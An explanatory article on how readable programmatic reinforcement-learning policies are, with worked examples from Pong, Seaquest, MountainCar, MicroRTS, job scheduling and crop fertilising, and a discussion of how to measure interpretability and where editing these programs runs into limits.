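Someone may read a policy to predict its next action, explain a past decision, find a fault or make a change. A program can be good for some of these purposes and bad for others.

Predicting one action from a short program only takes arithmetic. Explaining a past decision is also fairly easy if someone recorded the inputs. For example, ProRL's scheduling program first checks whether to use the rule "most work remaining first". If its other four inputs are 0.5, the program uses that rule only when ST, the unevenness of the remaining operation times, is below 0.63. If the program stopped using the rule at 2 p.m., a manager could see from the recorded inputs that ST had risen above 0.63. The program doesn't show why 0.63 is a good place to switch.

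A reader must understand the task to find a fault in a program. For example, the TORCS program's very narrow band around the centre line looks odd only to someone who knows how wide the track is.

A reader can easily change the width of that band but can't tell from the code alone whether the car will still get round the next bend, because the code contains no model of the car. To find out, someone has to run the edited program or analyse it together with the equations of motion.

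### Running time and size as stand-ins for effort

Studies with people are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that a computer can make. They started from simulatability, Zachary Lipton's term for how easily a person can work through a model's calculations, which could mean working out one action or reading the whole policy. Reading all of VIPER's 4,879-leaf tree for half-cheetah would be impractical, but if the tree were balanced, working out each action would take only 12 or 13 comparisons. Kohler and colleagues therefore use a policy's running time per action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and its size in bytes for the effort of reading it all.

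These measurements can easily reflect the software that runs a policy instead of the policy itself. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that trees with 64 tests averaged 79 microseconds per action as plain Python and 236 in a standard machine learning library. Kohler and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting every policy as simple Python that performs one operation after another. Before this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores even when they differed greatly in size.

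One of their rewritten policies is for MountainCar. With descriptive names added, it reads:

```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
choose the action with the largest value
```

When the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and moving left at 0.02, the policy computes values of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27 and pushes left. When the car is moving right at the same speed, the values are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and the policy pushes right. The policy mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. Most readers would find that summary more useful than the formulas, but working it out takes some effort. Reproducing a 100-step episode by hand would take 1,200 multiplications and additions.

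No type of policy was best overall. Trees took less time per action than neural networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A small network best balanced simplicity and reward on LunarLander, while a tree did so on Pong. On LunarLander, policies could also be simpler, up to a point, without losing reward. Kohler and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict the complexity of a good policy from features of its environment. The number of readings in the state was the most important feature, accounting for 81% of the total importance in predicting running time and 36% in predicting size.

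Both measurements miss a lot of what makes code readable. Renaming TrackPos to x7 would make the racing program smaller and no slower, but harder to understand. A small policy can therefore still be unclear, although a very large size is good evidence that nobody will read the whole policy.

### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues developed a test called LINT, which translates a program into ordinary language and back:

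1. A language model reads the program and explains it in plain words, without going line by line or using programming jargon.
2. Another copy of the model checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the system requests a new explanation.
3. A third copy writes five programs from the explanation, without seeing the original.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the closest of the five.

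The ban on jargon is important, because an explanation could otherwise just dictate the code. With enough dictation, even a neural network would pass.

Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4, now an old model, to study 30 policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. A search algorithm wrote 20 of the policies and people wrote 10. To make the policies harder to read, the researchers added lines that didn't change what the policies did. In the table, "same action" is the share of game states in which the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original. "Same result" is the share of ten opponents against which the two policies both won, both drew or both lost.

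| Policies | Useless lines added | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the search | 0 | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| Written by the search | 10 | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| Written by the search | 23 | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| Written by people | 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Written by people | 38 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Written by people | 71 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The scores fall as the clutter grows, as they should in this test. A policy picked at random from the other 19 synthesised ones chose the same action 73.3% of the time and got the same result 61.5% of the time, so with 23 useless lines the explanation was no better than a random pick. The clean programs' score of 0.840 is only 0.070 higher than the score from picking the other policy with the most similar pattern of play. Keeping the best of five attempts also raises the scores. If each attempt had a 30% chance of being right, at least one of the five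 would be right 83% of the time.

Bashir and colleagues also tried ten short C programs for standard exercises such as sorting and computing factorials. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten, but none of the versions taken from a contest for unreadable code. This is weaker evidence than the results for policies, because GPT-4 can already write programs for these exercises and needs little from an explanation beyond which exercise it describes.

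An average over many states is also of limited use for finding faults. If a rule applies in one state out of 200, leaving it out of the explanation lowers the action score by at most half a percentage point, even if that rule makes the car crash.

The score also depends on the model's knowledge. A policy that scores well with GPT-4 may still confuse a beginner at strategy games, and a newer model could raise the score without any change to the program. Bashir and colleagues still consider studies with people the gold standard.

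One of their examples shows how easily a reader can misjudge a program. The original policy trained workers in an inner loop, which gave this order priority over all others. The rebuilt policy trained them in the outer loop, together with other orders, so training workers seemed to have lost its priority. But early in the game the player has no barracks for training soldiers and too few resources to build one. Both policies train workers first because there is no other way to spend resources. A reader who knows the code but not the game's rules would probably conclude that the two policies behave differently.

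### Few studies with people

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* includes one of the few studies that asked people about programmatic policies. It presents INTERPRETER, a method that distils a neural network into a decision tree and prints the tree as Python. Each test in the tree compares one input, or the difference between two, with a cutoff. Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods designed to be interpretable. They rated how well they could see which inputs matter, how the policy uses them, and whether it picks the right action for the right reasons. INTERPRETER got the highest rating on all three questions.

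The paper calls its study limited. All the participants were specialists, and the paper recommends including people from outside machine learning. A bigger weakness is that the study collected opinions, and a participant may find a program clear but still predict its actions wrongly. The study also covers only one simple game.

Bashir and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had systematically evaluated the interpretability of programmatic policies, probably because participants have to understand both programming and the task. In 2026, Hu and colleagues still left such studies of ProRL to future work. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models with equations, but those studies mostly concern classifiers. The results may not carry over to policies, because a policy's action affects its next input in a way that a classifier's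 answer usually doesn't. Hiding a fault in a program and counting how many readers find it would test auditing more directly.

### Faults that people found and fixed

The best-known fault is in Pong, where Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that policies can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent follows the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball are 99.9% correlated, and a policy can score well by tracking the paddle. Many policies did much worse in a modified game where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball.

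INTERPRETER's Pong program had the same fault, and it was visible in the code. One of the program's six conditions used Enemy.y, the vertical position of the opponent's paddle. Replacing it with Ball.y stopped the program from getting worse in the modified game, and it still played the normal game as well as before. Delfosse and colleagues had instead fixed the problem by hiding the opponent and training a new agent.

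This example strongly supports using readable names, because a reader can spot a suspicious variable that ordinary test scores don't reveal. But the researchers already knew what to look for. A solver found that another Pong tree missed balls near the edge of the screen. That flaw involved no suspicious name and would be much harder to spot by reading.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, and the game's manual says that the aim is to rescue divers. But the agent earns reward for killing enemies and none for rescuing divers, so neither the network nor the INTERPRETER program learned to bring them to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the 32-node program:

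```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The share of cases where the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The change was very easy to make, but the line isn't obvious. It compares a diver's horizontal position with zero, presumably because the program records an absent diver's position as 0. The figures don't show how many divers the agent rescued in total, or whether it killed fewer enemies.

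Tennis required a bigger change, because INTERPRETER's trees couldn't match the network. The researchers extracted one 32-node program for playing above the net and another for playing below it, then added a test to choose between them. The combination beat a single 64-node program. People can therefore also improve a program by using their knowledge of the task to divide it into parts.

Hu and colleagues describe ProRL's scheduling programs as editable too, but they don't report any edits by hand.

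### What a clear name can hide

A reader of ProRL's program would probably assume that a high value of LD, short for "machine load balance", means that the machines have similar loads. It means the opposite, because the formula is

LD = (largest load − smallest load) / largest load,

which is 0 when the loads are equal and approaches 1 when they are very uneven. The printed definition of a load is also surprising, because it counts only the shortest operation on each machine, plus any others of the same length. Suppose one machine has operations of 5 and 90 minutes and another has operations of 5 and 10. Their total workloads are 95 and 15 minutes, but both "loads" are 5, so LD is 0.

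Hu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.1 the program and these formulas, and asked for an explanation. According to its summary, the program prefers jobs with the most work remaining when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". If "resources" means the machines, this is backwards, because LD has a coefficient of +0.79 in that condition, so uneven loads make the program more likely to choose the rule. Hu and colleagues present the summary as a clear explanation of the whole policy. They also suggest checking such explanations against the signs of the coefficients, which would have caught this.

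Some names in a program stand for a neural network. In Karel's grid world, the simulator computes frontIsClear exactly. On a physical robot, a vision network might have to compute it from camera images. The program "while frontIsClear: move" would be just as readable, but if the network failed to recognise one wall in a hundred, the robot would drive into that wall. A proof that the program never hits a wall would have to assume that frontIsClear is always correct, or also cover the network.

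INTERPRETER avoided this problem in Atari games by reading object positions from the game's memory. Several other methods use trained networks to find the objects in the image. A program's actions can also be opaque. In Qiu and Zhu's maze program, for example, the word "up" calls a neural network that makes the robot walk.

Reading a program may not reveal that an input is missing. If the list of objects in Seaquest omits the oxygen gauge, no program that uses the list can tell when the submarine needs air. Some systems treat the walls in Ms. Pac-Man as background, although the player needs them to find a way through the maze. INTERPRETER also removes inputs that don't change, which cuts the number of inputs for Seaquest from 172 to 54. This makes the program easier to read, but it assumes that those inputs will stay constant when someone uses the program elsewhere.

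### Reading a program to understand a network

A distilled program is poor evidence of how its neural teacher works, even if it copies the teacher's behavior very closely.

The Pong fault shows why. If the teacher follows the ball, a tree can copy its actions nearly as well by following the opponent's paddle, because the paddle is almost always at the same height as the ball. The algorithm that grows the tree may then choose Enemy.y because it fits the recorded examples very slightly better. An auditor reading the tree would wrongly conclude that the network follows the paddle. A sensible-looking tree can also lead an auditor to miss that the network relies on the paddle.

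More examples from ordinary games wouldn't help much, because the two heights would remain correlated. A distilled program can suggest what to test, but the auditor has to break the correlation and test the network itself, for instance in the version with the motionless opponent. This problem doesn't arise if the program replaces the network.

### Edits with delayed effects

An example from farming shows that the effects of a small edit can be hard to foresee. INTERPRETER distilled a human expert's schedule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator into a short program with understandable names. The expert applied 27 units after 39 days, 35 after 45 and 54 after 80. The program copied the expert's actions with 100% accuracy, and an agricultural researcher confirmed that the inputs it relies on make sense.

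The program doesn't test the date directly, though. One of its conditions is

```
nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50
```

which subtracts a number of days from an amount of nitrogen. The doses and dates fit if "nitrogen" is the total applied so far and this condition triggers both later doses. On day 45 the total is 27, and 27 − 45 = −18. On day 80 it is 62, and 62 − 80 is also −18. The tree apparently found a coincidence in the expert's schedule and used one condition for two dates.

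Suppose a farmer changes the first dose, which is clearly labelled in the program, from 27 to 37 units. On day 45 the difference is only −8, so the program waits until day 55 to apply the second dose. If that dose is still 35 units, the third moves from day 80 to day 90. The sizes of the later doses could change too, because another condition compares nitrogen with the weight of the plants. Testing the edited program over a whole season would reveal the delays, which aren't visible from the edited line alone.
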